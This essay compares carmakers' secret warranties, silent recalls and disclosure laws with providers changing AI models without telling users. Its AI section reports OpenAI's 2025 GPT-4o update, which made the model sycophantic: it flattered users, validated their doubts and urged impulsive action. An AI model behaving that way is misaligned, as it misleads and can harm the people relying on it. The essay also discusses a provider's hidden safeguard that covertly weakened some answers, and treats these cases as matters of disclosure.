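# Secret warranties and silent recalls as an analogy for undisclosed AI model patches

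## How carmakers fixed known defects without telling owners

Companies that run AI models sometimes change them after release without telling users. Carmakers have been doing something similar for longer. They found faults in cars already on the road, worked out repairs, and told their dealers or regional offices but not the owners. The comparison may support a duty to disclose changes to AI models, depending on the details of the car cases and on some distinctions that car owners and some lawyers tend to blur.

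### Who learns of the defect, and who pays

A warranty is a carmaker's written promise to repair defects at its own expense for a set time or mileage. The owner has a copy of the terms. When the period ends, the owner pays for repairs unless the carmaker chooses to cover them.

A technical service bulletin is a carmaker's notice to dealers on how to diagnose and repair a recurring problem. According to Consumer Reports' *Get Your Car Fixed for (Almost) Free*, a typical bulletin explains how to check for the problem and lists the part numbers, the repair procedure and the hours of labor paid for the job. Few bulletins offer a free repair. Consumer Reports (2014) found that the free summaries on the government's auto-safety website were often vague and that the full text could take four to six weeks to arrive by mail. Anyone can now read the bulletins on that site for free.

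A secret warranty is a carmaker's policy of paying for a repair beyond the written warranty without telling the owners who qualify. Carmakers prefer other names, such as "policy adjustment" or "goodwill program". According to the Center for Auto Safety's *Secret Warranties*, a secret warranty differs from an ordinary favor because headquarters has set a policy and told its regional offices, and usually dealers, but not owners. If a dealer persuades the manufacturer to pay for one good customer's gearbox, that is an ordinary favor.

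A recall is a formal campaign in which a carmaker notifies the regulator and owners of a safety defect and repairs it for free. In the United States, a carmaker must report a defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days of determining that it affects safety. The carmaker plainly admits the defect in this report. For example, in its letter to NHTSA about ignition switches, General Motors (2014) stated that it had decided a safety defect existed in the models and years it listed.

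*Secret Warranty Laws*, a guide for car owners by the law firm Gibbs Mura, uses "silent recall" as another name for a secret warranty. The term is more useful in a narrower sense, to mean correcting a defect, especially one that affects safety, without the notices a recall requires. In most states, a carmaker may be within the law if it doesn't tell owners about peeling paint, but it breaks the law if it doesn't tell them about a defective airbag.

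| | Who learns of the defect | Who pays after the written warranty ends |
|---|---|---|
| Technical service bulletin | Dealers, and owners who look it up | Usually the owner |
| Secret warranty | Regional offices, usually dealers, and owners who press their complaint | The carmaker for those who press; other owners pay for themselves |
| Silent recall | Company staff, sometimes dealers | The carmaker, for the cars it chooses to correct |
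| Recall | The regulator, owners and the public | The carmaker |

Nobody has a reliable count of secret warranties. The Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, estimates that more than 500 exist at any one time, and in 1987 it identified ten that covered 30 million vehicles and $3 billion in repairs. Sovern (1995), *Toward the Regulation of Secret Warranties*, a peer-reviewed article, repeats these figures but takes them from the Center and its staff, so it does not confirm them. The Center also reports that whistleblowers gave it company lists showing 41 programs at Toyota in 1988 and as many as 48 at Nissan. Consumer Reports found far fewer in its own search, with one or two at a time from many manufacturers and half a dozen or more at Honda in 2014. But its reporters found these programs in service bulletins, so they would have missed any that a carmaker kept out of them.

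### Ford's rust program

One of the earliest known secret warranties covered rust. According to the Center for Auto Safety, Ford set up "Limited Service Program" J-67 for 12 million cars and trucks from model years 1969 to 1972. Ford sent a bulletin about the program only to its regional offices and told them to run it "without dealership notification" and on "an individual complaint basis". Ford would pay up to the full cost of repairing rust and paint damage, even when the bill exceeded $1,000.

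Because dealers weren't told about the program, a dealer could honestly tell the owner of a rusting pickup that he knew of no help from Ford. Owners who accepted that answer paid for the repair or drove a rusty truck. The money went to owners who took their complaints beyond the dealer to someone at Ford who had seen the bulletin.

J-67 is well known, but the Center is the only source for the instruction's wording and the sums paid. There is some further evidence that Ford knew about the rust. According to *Remembering Phil Edmonston*, an obituary by Canada's Automobile Protection Association, which he founded, Edmonston obtained an internal Ford report, leaked by a whistleblower, which showed that Fords rusted sooner than competitors' cars. Where road crews spread salt, some had to come off the road within five years. This evidence isn't fully independent of the Center, because Edmonston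 found the report in its Washington offices. The obituary doesn't mention J-67 or any payments.

Edmonston took the papers home and started a campaign called Rusty Ford Owners. Carmakers and the Canadian government eventually agreed on a corrosion code that gave owners there a published warranty of five or six years against rust.

### Toyota's pulsating brakes

The Toyota case is better documented, because a newspaper covered the lawsuit and Toyota responded. In 1988 a public-interest law firm in Los Angeles filed a nationwide class action over pulsating brakes on Camrys from model years 1983 to 1986. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota Is Accused of Fraud in Brake Defect Suit*, the firm alleged that Toyota told dealers in March 1986 how to relieve the problem and sent them further instructions a year later, but never told owners. Repairs cost $790 to $1,380 a car, not including the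 replacement of worn tires. One plaintiff, a nurse from Santa Monica, had spent at least $600 before she learned that other Camrys had the same problem.

John Phillips, the firm's co-director, said that owners who knew the fault was Toyota's and complained loudly enough got free repairs, while those who thought the problem was unique to their own car had to pay. Toyota's spokeswoman did not really contradict him. She said that dealers decided "on a case-by-case basis" whether a customer should pay once the warranty had ended, and that the pulsation was minor, did not affect braking or steering control, and was not a safety issue.

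The Center for Auto Safety, which helped bring the case, reports that Toyota settled. Toyota agreed to notify all present and past owners, reimburse those who had already paid, and repair the affected cars that still needed it. The Center puts the cost to Toyota at more than $100 million, and no independent source for the terms or the total has come to light. The estimate is at least plausible. The Times gave about 400,000 as the number of Camrys that might have the fault, without knowing how many did. At $790 to $1,380 a repair, $100 million pays for roughly 72,000 to 127,000 cars, or between a fifth and a third of them. (The Center's own figure for the repair, up to $1,800, would make the share smaller.)

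### General Motors' ignition switch

Unlike rust and shuddering brakes, which cost owners money, the defective General Motors ignition switch killed people. It is also much better documented, because GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to investigate it and later admitted the main facts to prosecutors.

In an ignition switch, a small spring-loaded plunger holds the key in the "Run" position. GM required that turning the key out of Run take at least 15 newton-centimeters of torque. The supplier's tests in 2001 and early 2002 showed that the switch fell short, but it was approved anyway by the engineer in charge, who wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell". GM installed it in the Saturn Ion, on sale from 2002, then in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars. A driver's knee could knock the key into "Accessory", which cut the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes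 and airbags. GM admitted all this in the statement of facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015).

On February 28, 2005, GM sent dealers a first notice explaining the ignition switch's low torque. GM warned of a possible "stall" and asked dealers to advise customers to take unessential items off their key chains. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) points out that such notices go to dealers, not consumers. Later that year GM replaced the notice with a formal service bulletin and told dealers to give customers who complained a small insert for the head of the key. The manager who controlled the bulletin's wording had ordered the word "stall" left out to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention, so a dealer who searched the bulletins for "stall" would not find this one. By 2014 only about 430 customers had received the insert.

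GM partly disclosed the fault in June 2005. After reporters had experienced the shutoffs themselves, it said publicly that a driver could cut the engine by bumping the key, and told a newspaper that it saw no safety concern. Its engineers seem to have believed this. They had not realized that the shutoff also disabled the airbags, so they treated the switch as a matter of customer satisfaction and cost. They rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car.

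In April 2006, the engineer who had approved the weak switch authorized a new one with a longer plunger. It went into production some time after June 26, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. Against accepted GM practice, he ordered that the part number stay the same, so no one could tell a good switch from a bad one without taking it apart. GM put the stronger switch into new cars but left the old one in the cars it had already sold.

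The unchanged part number hindered the investigation years later. An engineer who had been tracking Cobalt crashes noticed that the airbags failed in model years 2005 to 2007 and apparently not in later ones. If every car had the same switch, as the part number indicated, the switch could hardly explain the difference. In May 2012 investigators measured the torque of switches in a salvage yard. Most of those from model years 2003 to 2007 fell below specification, and the readings rose partway through the 2007 model year. When the lead investigator asked the switch engineer what had changed, he denied any relevant change.

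The answer came from outside the company in April 2013, when a lawyer for the family of a woman killed in Georgia showed the engineer X-ray photographs of two switches with plungers of visibly different lengths. The engineer still denied knowing of a change, but the next day he took two switches apart and saw the difference. In his Senate testimony, *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), Valukas blamed the unchanged part number for "years of confusion among investigators".

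It does not explain the whole delay. GM had recorded the change internally, and an engineering note of March 2007 mentioned the stronger plunger. By the spring of 2012, some GM staff knew that the switch was a safety defect, regardless of why later cars didn't have it. They still spent about 20 months refining the explanation and the remedy, although the law allowed five working days. GM reported the defect to NHTSA for 619,122 cars on February 7, 2014, and added 748,024 on February 25, according to WWNO (2014). The recall eventually reached about 2.6 million cars worldwide.

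Congress had set no criminal penalty for failing to report a defect, so in 2015 prosecutors charged GM with wire fraud and with a scheme to conceal a defect from its regulator. GM agreed to forfeit $900 million, and prosecutors deferred the prosecution for three years.

Counts of the deaths differ. GM at first acknowledged 13, and 15 by 2015. The compensation fund that GM set up under the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries and paid $594.5 million, CNNMoney (2015) reported. The fund accepted only 399 of 4,343 claims, according to Fortune (2015). But Feinberg's staff made no technical evaluations and disregarded any negligence by the driver, and Autoblog (2015) noted that another factor, such as alcohol or an unfastened seatbelt, was present in 61 percent of the accepted claims. The switch may therefore have caused fewer than the 124 deaths for which the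 fund paid.

Valukas's independence is also open to question. GM paid for his report, and his law firm later represented GM in the agreement with prosecutors. The Center for Auto Safety (2014) wrote to him that he had built "a corporate defense against criminal charges" and had left out documents showing that senior managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. That objection concerns what GM's leaders knew in 2005. It doesn't affect the account of the bulletin, the part number or the 20 months, because GM admitted those facts.

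GM's handling of the switch was closer to an incomplete silent recall than to a secret warranty. GM corrected the defect on the production line and told nobody outside the company, but it had no hidden policy of replacing the switch in older cars, so existing owners were left with the old part.

### Why carmakers kept quiet

Sovern describes the choice a carmaker faces when a fault appears after the warranty has ended. Doing nothing is cheapest at first, but an owner with a large repair bill may buy another make next time. A recall or an open offer keeps those owners but costs far more, because the carmaker must write to every owner and more of them bring their cars in. News reports may also put off new buyers. The middle option is a quiet policy of free repairs for the customers most likely to leave, who tend to see the repair as generosity and praise the company for it.

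A carmaker saves money when only the owners who complain get free repairs. Suppose 100,000 cars develop the same fault after the warranty ends, each repair costs $800, and one owner in ten complains hard enough to get it free.

- With a secret warranty, the carmaker pays for 10,000 repairs, or $8 million. The other 90,000 owners pay $72 million.
- If the carmaker announces the policy and 70,000 owners use it, the carmaker pays $56 million and the remaining owners pay $24 million.

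Assuming every owner has the work done, the repairs cost $80 million whether or not the carmaker tells owners about the defect. If it doesn't tell them, customers pay $48 million that the carmaker would otherwise have paid.

Fear of admitting fault is harder to document than cost, but the GM case provides some evidence. GM worded its bulletin to avoid the regulator's notice. It also had reason to worry about lawsuits, since any written notice of a defect can end up in front of a jury. The plaintiffs in two of the crash lawsuits found the 2005 bulletin and built their cases on it.

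Carmakers reply that these repairs are goodwill, that they owe nothing once a warranty has expired, and that helping some customers does not wrong the others. The argument has some merit. Most carmakers do set money aside for individual favors, and in the invented example the 90,000 owners who pay are no worse off than if the carmaker had helped nobody. Consumer Reports adds that often only a small share of cars have the fault, and an announcement could bring in tens of thousands of owners who want a free repair "just in case". It also finds that carmakers today often write to all known owners when they extend a warranty, although second and third owners may never get the letter.

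The defense works for real favors, but it is weak when headquarters has written down a policy and ordered its staff to conceal it. In 1972, according to the Center for Auto Safety, Mazda doubled its coverage for rotary-engine damage and instructed staff that "owners are not to be informed of the extended coverage". Under such a policy, the company has already decided to pay instead of judging each case on its merits, and an owner gets the money only if she guesses that the coverage exists. Five states now require carmakers to tell owners about such policies.

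## What the disclosure laws require of carmakers

### The Ford settlement of 1980

Much of the wording of the five state laws first appeared in a federal settlement with Ford. In 1978 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged Ford with failing to disclose piston scuffing, a defect in some of its four- and six-cylinder engines. The pistons got too little oil and scraped against the cylinder walls, which could badly damage the engine. According to the complaint, published with the order in the FTC's *In the Matter of Ford Motor Company* (1980), Ford knew or should have known of the defect by February 1976 and confirmed the cause that August. In mid-1977 it set up programs to pay for damaged engines. Many owners still got nothing, because they had never heard of the programs, their cars fell outside the limits, or their dealers didn't follow the rules.

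Ford settled in October 1980 without admitting it had broken the law. The order covered scuffed pistons, worn camshafts and cracked engine blocks in vehicles from model years 1974 to 1978. It also set rules for faults Ford had yet to discover. Whenever Ford adopted a new "adjustment program", a policy of paying for repairs beyond the written warranty, it had 30 days to tell its dealers and 120 days to write to every owner whose car might qualify. The letter had to describe the fault and its symptoms, what might happen if the owner left it unrepaired, any way to avoid the fault, and the terms of the offer. Ford also had to refund owners who had paid for the repair before they heard of the program.

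Ford's obligations were weaker for ordinary service bulletins. It had to write plain-language explanations of bulletins about engine and transmission repairs costing more than $125, but it only had to send them to people who asked. To encourage requests, Ford agreed to set up a toll-free number, supply dealers with posters and buy full-page advertisements in six national magazines.

Commissioner Robert Pitofsky voted for the order but doubted that this part would work. An owner would have to send for the bulletins, understand them well enough to diagnose the car, and then complain to Ford. The Center for Auto Safety and the offices of two state attorneys general had told the FTC that the method would fail. Pitofsky thought that letters to owners would "probably be essential" if carmakers were to make serious defects known. But the order required Ford to write to owners only when it had decided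 to pay for repairs, and the state laws kept that limit.

Most of the order's terms lasted eight years, and the FTC did not extend them to the rest of the industry. The Center for Auto Safety reports that the agency brought similar cases against General Motors, Volkswagen, Honda and Chrysler but dropped the demand for notice. The Center also reports that the agency gave up trying to expose secret warranties after the change of administration in 1981.

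In 1980 the Federal Trade Commission charged General Motors with failing to tell owners about serious defects in three engine and transmission components. It settled the case in 1983 by accepting a national arbitration program, in which owners brought their complaints one at a time. The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's decision in *Center for Auto Safety v. F.T.C.* (1984), and many state attorneys general objected that it gave owners too little protection.

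In the program's first 20 months, more than 100,000 people received over $40 million, or roughly $400 each, and 97 percent of those who completed the process won something. *General Motors Corp. v. Abrams* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 1989) quotes the FTC's chairman for these figures. The 97 percent excludes everyone who paid for a repair and never learned about the program.

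### California's law, clause by clause

California's legislature passed its law in 1993, and it took effect the following January. The California Civil Code's *Motor Vehicle Warranty Adjustment Programs* (2005) defines an adjustment program as any program or policy that extends the warranty beyond its stated limit, or any offer to pay some or all of the cost of repairing a condition that may substantially affect a vehicle's durability, reliability or performance. The definition excludes work done under a safety or emissions recall and "ad hoc adjustments made by a manufacturer on a case-by-case basis".

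The carmaker's duties begin when it adopts a program, regardless of when it learned of the defect. If it knows that a gearbox tends to fail just after the warranty ends and it pays nobody, this law doesn't require it to tell anyone. Because an announced program costs far more than a quiet one, the law might lead a company to help no one, or to look for a way to help a few people that doesn't count as a program.

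A carmaker that adopts a program has 90 days to notify all owners and lessees of qualifying vehicles by first-class mail, describing the condition and the main terms. It may mail safety and emissions recall notices first. It must also send a copy of the letter to the New Motor Vehicle Board, part of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, and the board makes the letters available to the public. The public copy helps anyone who buys the car later, because the mailed letter went to whoever owned the car at the time.

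The carmaker must notify dealers of the program in writing within 30 days. A dealer who has received a service bulletin about the program must explain its main terms to any customer who comes in with the fault. Both duties are meant to prevent the kind of secrecy seen in Ford's J-67 rust program. But the law defines a service bulletin as a notice that the carmaker has filed with NHTSA, so on a literal reading, a dealer who learned of the program from some other document may have no duty to mention it.

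An owner who paid for the repair before learning of the program can claim a refund on the program's terms. She must write to the carmaker within two years of paying. The carmaker then has 21 business days to allow or refuse the claim, and must give specific reasons in writing if it refuses. The two years run from the payment even if nobody has told her about the program. For example, if she pays in March 2020 and the carmaker adopts a program in June 2022, her deadline passes before the carmaker has to notify her.

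Finally, dealers must tell prospective buyers how to get service bulletins, and a sign in the showroom is enough. The *California Code, Civil Code* (2025) gives the sign's current wording, which says that federal law requires carmakers to send bulletins describing defects to NHTSA, and that the bulletins "are not recalls". By law, the sign is not an admission by the dealer or the carmaker that any vehicle has a defect, so dealers can point buyers to the bulletins without creating evidence for a lawsuit.

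The law sets no fine or damages of its own, but owners keep any other legal remedies they have. In practice, that can mean suing under California's general law against unlawful business practices.

### Where the other four states differ

Connecticut, Virginia, Wisconsin and Maryland also require a letter within 90 days. Virginia, Wisconsin and Maryland require a general notice to new buyers that starts with almost the same words as one in Ford's settlement: "Sometimes" the company offers a program to pay for certain repairs. The most important differences between the laws concern enforcement and dealers.

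Wisconsin gives owners the strongest incentive to sue. Its statute *Motor vehicle adjustment programs* entitles an owner who wins to twice her financial loss, plus costs and reasonable attorney fees. Few people would hire a lawyer over a $500 repair without such a rule.

Virginia treats a breach as a violation of its consumer protection act. However, the Code of Virginia's *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers' Warranty Adjustment Act* (1991) excuses a carmaker if the owner tells it that she qualifies and it repairs the car within 30 days after the 90-day notice period ends. An owner who never got a letter is unlikely to know that she qualifies, so the owners most able to prompt a repair are those who would have complained anyway. Virginia owners can also request any document the carmaker has issued about a condition that may substantially affect durability, reliability or performance, even if no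 payment program covers the condition. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Chapter 743g* lets owners request bulletins about adjustment programs or an index to them.

Maryland passed its law in 2007, the last of the five. As introduced, the Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 747* (2007) would have made dealers explain a program to customers who came in for the repair, but the final law exempts them. According to the Center for Auto Safety's *Maryland Secret Warranty Law*, a dealer need only print on the back of the repair order that information is available from NHTSA. The carmaker must still give dealers the details in a form that is easy to pass on, so a dealer may have the terms of a free repair on file and lawfully charge a customer who doesn't ask.

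The Center also says that the state attorney general's office planned to publish the programs on a state website but agreed to drop the plan after the industry objected. The lack of a public list mostly hurts second and third owners, because some programs run for years. Saab, Toyota and Volkswagen each covered engine failures from oil sludge for eight years, and a letter sent at the start would not have reached someone who bought the car in the sixth year.

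Maryland's refund rule, though, is more generous than California's. Under the Maryland Code, an owner may claim within two years of paying or one year of the carmaker's letter, whichever is later. The woman who paid in March 2020 would still have a year from the date of the letter.

### The Ford Focus ignition locks

All five laws distinguish a program from a series of individual favors, and none of the five carmaker duties applies if the payments are favors. Ford Focus owners tested that distinction in a California lawsuit they filed in 2006.

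Their complaint concerned the ignition lock, where the key goes, rather than the ignition switch that failed in GM's cars. A Ford engineer explained in an email that the Focus lock sat at an awkward angle. Drivers tended to pull the key out before the lock was ready to release it, and over time this bent the small metal tumblers inside until the key would no longer turn and the car wouldn't start. Ford's warranty repair rate was 24.3 percent for the 2000 Focus. It fell to 3.1 percent for the 2002 model after design and manufacturing changes, then rose to 12 percent for the 2003 model. Richard Smith, one of the two plaintiffs, had bought a 2003 Focus new. His lock failed at 56,705 miles, past the 36,000-mile warranty limit, and he paid $521 for a new one.

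Under its "After-Warranty Assistance" program, Ford had replaced 16,227 locks for free on other owners' Focuses from model years 2000 to 2006. The plaintiffs argued that this was too many replacements of the same part to be individual favors, and that Ford therefore had an adjustment program and should have written to every owner.

In *Snyder et al v. Ford Motor Company* (2010), Judge Maxine Chesney of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Ford without a trial. Her main reasons were that Ford's assistance was open to customers with any repair after the warranty had ended, with nothing in its materials specific to ignition locks, and that Ford's manual told dealers to decide each case separately. The plaintiffs argued that the manual's questions for dealers to consider were conditions of eligibility. Chesney replied that a decision can be "ad hoc" and still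 follow some standards.

She compared two earlier cases. In one, owners alleged that BMW had a plan to reimburse 3 Series buyers for replacement tires, and the court let the secret-warranty claim go ahead. In the other, an owner alleged that Hyundai had routinely refused claims for certain repairs as too late "while quietly paying for repairs for the most vocal" owners. The court held that this was not enough to show an adjustment program.

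The plaintiffs appealed and lost again in *Smith v. Ford Motor Company* (2011). The Ninth Circuit judges noted that Ford's internal documents did not mention ignition locks and gave only vague guidelines, and the number of repairs did not change their minds. The decision is unpublished and not binding precedent, but it shows how hard the claim is to prove.

Under these rulings, a carmaker can avoid having to notify owners by keeping its policy vague. A written instruction to replace a particular part on particular cars counts as a program, so every owner must get a letter. No letter is required if the company pays from a general fund for customers it would like to keep, even if thousands of payments go toward one part. The questions in Ford's manual pick out the same customers a secret warranty is meant to satisfy. They included whether the person was a long-time customer, whether help would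 influence the next purchase, and "Was this an especially upset customer?"

Ford's argument has some merit, however. If carmakers had to write to all owners whenever they helped one, they might stop helping. The plaintiffs also couldn't work out how many Focus owners had paid for replacement locks, because the Ford Escape used the same lock. That number mattered because if Ford had paid for nearly everyone, the payments would have looked much more like a uniform policy.

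The FTC's order against Ford had excluded case-by-case payments only if they were "not pursuant to a general commitment to pay for specified services". California left that phrase out of its law, but including it might not have saved the claim. Ford's manual didn't specify ignition locks, so its assistance would probably have been excluded under the older wording too.

The plaintiffs also argued that Ford should have disclosed the defect itself, but both courts rejected this. Under their reading of California law, a carmaker that has made no false statement must disclose a defect that appears after the warranty ends only if it is a safety risk. They reasoned that every part wears out eventually and carmakers always know roughly when. If that knowledge made them liable, the time limit on a warranty would mean nothing. The plaintiffs said that a car that won't start can leave its driver stranded,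 but the courts found this danger too speculative. Public Citizen, a consumer group, asked the Ninth Circuit to refer the question to California's Supreme Court, but the judges refused.

There is little evidence about how well carmakers comply with the five laws. The Center for Auto Safety says they get around the duty to notify by using phrases in bulletins such as "check for availability of good will assistance". It gives no count of such bulletins, but the phrase would fit within the exclusion that protected Ford. Consumer Reports found that carmakers now often write to owners when they extend a warranty, which suggests better compliance. However, the laws may not be the reason, since carmakers may also write to owners to keep them as customers.

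### Federal law: bulletins and software

No federal law requires carmakers to tell owners about secret warranties, but federal law does require them to send NHTSA copies of their notices to dealers and owners about defects, including defects unrelated to safety. For years this did little to help owners. In 2007 the Center complained that the agency discarded bulletins on non-safety defects, the only defects that Maryland's law covers. In 2012 Congress ordered NHTSA to put the notices online.

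The filing rule covers notices that go to more than one dealer, distributor or owner. A memo that stays inside the company, as Ford's J-67 bulletin did, probably would not have to be filed. Owners also have to search for filed bulletins, which is harder when a carmaker words them evasively, as GM did for its ignition switch.

Safety defects are subject to the much stricter recall rules, and software has made it less obvious when those apply. In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. The next month, Tesla sent its cars an over-the-air update, a software change delivered wirelessly, to help them detect flashing emergency lights in the dark. Tesla did not file a recall, and on October 12, 2021, NHTSA asked the company for its technical or legal grounds for not filing. The agency's position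 was that a carmaker must file a recall if it uses an over-the-air update to reduce an unreasonable safety risk caused by a defect, just as it would if a mechanic replaced a part.

Tesla and the agency disagreed over whether there was a defect at all. A carmaker may improve a sound product without a recall, and the same code can be described as an improvement or a repair. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, because Autopilot's controls might not do enough to keep drivers attentive, but it said in its filing that it did not agree with the agency's analysis. That recall covered a broader problem than emergency lights, so it didn't settle whether the 2021 update should have been a recall.

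Tesla also delivered the 2023 remedy over the air, and to drivers it may have looked like any other update. The recall added a public description of the defect, a list of affected models, letters to owners, and a stated remedy that NHTSA could check. In April 2024, after more crashes in cars that had received the remedy, the agency opened an inquiry into whether it was adequate. The agency also planned to examine why Tesla had made other, apparently related changes outside the recall.

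The European Union, Japan and a number of other countries, but not the United States, apply UN Regulation No. 156, adopted in 2020. It avoids some of this argument because it covers software updates whether or not they correct a defect. Carmakers must keep records of the software versions on their vehicles and assess whether an update affects anything that regulators approved, such as the braking or steering. Software that affects these approved features can carry an identification number for each relevant regulation. If a change to the software requires a new or extended approval, the carmaker must change the number, and inspectors must be able to read it through a standard connection on the car. GM, by contrast, changed its ignition switch without changing the part number.

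The regulation also requires carmakers to tell drivers, before an over-the-air update begins, what the update is for, including whether it is part of a recall or serves a safety or security purpose. They must also explain how it will change the vehicle's functions, how long it should take, and which functions will be unavailable during the update. Afterward, they must tell the driver whether the update succeeded, what changed, and whether there are related changes to the user manual.

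## Changes to AI models that users were not told about

### What a provider can change behind the same name

Most people know an AI model only by its name, and the provider can change much about it without changing the name. It can change the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, by training it further or by storing the numbers less precisely to save money. It can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's message. It can tighten or loosen the safety filters that check requests and answers. It can also change which of several models answers a request (the routing) and how much a model reasons before it answers.

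*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that significantly alters how a system already in use behaves toward its users and that the provider does not make public. A patch is a change made to correct a known fault. Providers also change models to improve them or to cut costs, so only some silent updates are patches.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

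On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a noticeably more sycophantic one. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model answers prompts, OpenAI rates the answers using several reward signals, such as correctness and safety, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not measure how much each change contributed.

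Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. OpenAI had a warning but had not identified the fault, whereas GM had test results showing that its ignition switch was too weak.

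OpenAI did not announce the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had said too little. By Sunday, April 27, it could see a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The new system prompt was a patch in the strict sense, and users got it without having to complain. OpenAI published some details that week and a full account on May 2.

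OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said it would block future launches over behavior problems, even when other measurements looked good. It also promised to announce updates to ChatGPT's models "whether 'subtle' or not" and to explain their known limitations. It announced no remedy for people who had acted on the model's bad advice.

OpenAI has kept the promise at least once since. In *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI told paying users that it was updating that model, under the same name, to be more reliable with facts and give more focused answers. Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI has announced every such update, since an unannounced one would leave no public record.

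### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs code on a developer's computer. In the spring of 2026, many developers complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traced the complaints to three changes. None of them affected developers who used Anthropic's models directly through its API, the interface that other programs use to send requests to a model.

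Anthropic made the first change openly. On March 4 it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent and much faster. A message inside the program explained the change, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had also listed it in the changelog. Even so, many users complained that Anthropic had not drawn attention to it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*). Anthropic then added notices at startup and made the setting easier to choose, but most users stayed on medium. On April 7, Anthropic restored the higher default.

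The second change, which Anthropic released on March 26, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. The change was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour away. Instead, the program deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session. The model became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. Anthropic believes the bug also used up subscribers' usage limits faster, because the program could no longer reuse work stored from earlier requests.

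The bug got past code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated experiments inside Anthropic made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause. It fixed the bug on April 10 but did not explain it to users until April 23. During those 13 days, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, was answering complaints about the lower reasoning default.

The bug probably doesn't explain every complaint. Between late February and early March, Claude began to read fewer files before editing code, according to a widely shared analysis apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD. The bug did not exist yet, and the lower default came only toward the end of that period. Cherny replied that some of the data had probably been misread, because Anthropic had stopped showing users the model's full reasoning but had not reduced the reasoning itself.

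The third change was to the system prompt. On April 16 Anthropic told the model to keep its final responses to 100 words, unless a task needed more, and the text between its actions to 25 words. Weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the prompt to see what each one did, and one evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for two models. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

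Anthropic reset the usage limits of all subscribers on April 23. Unlike a secret warranty, this remedy also went to people who had never complained. It didn't depend on what anyone had lost, so a developer who had spent days correcting the model's mistakes got the same reset as someone who had hardly used it. Anthropic promised wider tests for every change to the system prompt and gradual releases for changes that might make the model less intelligent. It also set up an account on X to explain its product decisions, but it didn't promise to announce every change.

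### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a safeguard that deliberately weakened some answers without notifying the user. The safeguard was a launch feature rather than a patch, and it didn't fix a fault or take anything away from a model people were already using. But like an undisclosed patch, it leaves users unable to tell why an answer is poor.

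Fable 5 has classifiers, programs that detect requests on certain topics. When a request concerned a restricted area of cybersecurity or biology, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it, and the user saw a notice. Fable 5 still answered requests about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, but Anthropic limited how well it answered them and showed users no notice. The company estimated that this limit would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

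Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in the model's system card, its published report on the model's testing, risks and safeguards. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) described the disclosure as a paragraph buried in 319 pages. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the day after the launch, Anthropic's announcement listed the areas its classifiers covered but left out the one this safeguard covered. Readers of the system card could learn that the safeguard existed, but not whether it had affected a particular answer.

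Anthropic imposed the restriction because it worried that Fable 5 might help other companies build equally dangerous models without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it worried about most were also the most willing to break those terms. Anthropic later explained the secrecy in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it takes longer to make robust. Anthropic thought it could aim an invisible one more narrowly, and so release the model quickly while misclassifying very few harmless requests.

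Critics objected to both the restriction and the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. According to the essay, when a visible safeguard blocks a harmless request, the user can complain and the company can correct the classifier. If the safeguard is hidden, nobody knows there is anything to report, and the company could widen its scope without outsiders noticing. Safety researchers whose work resembles frontier development couldn't tell whether they were affected, and some hesitated to use the model at all.

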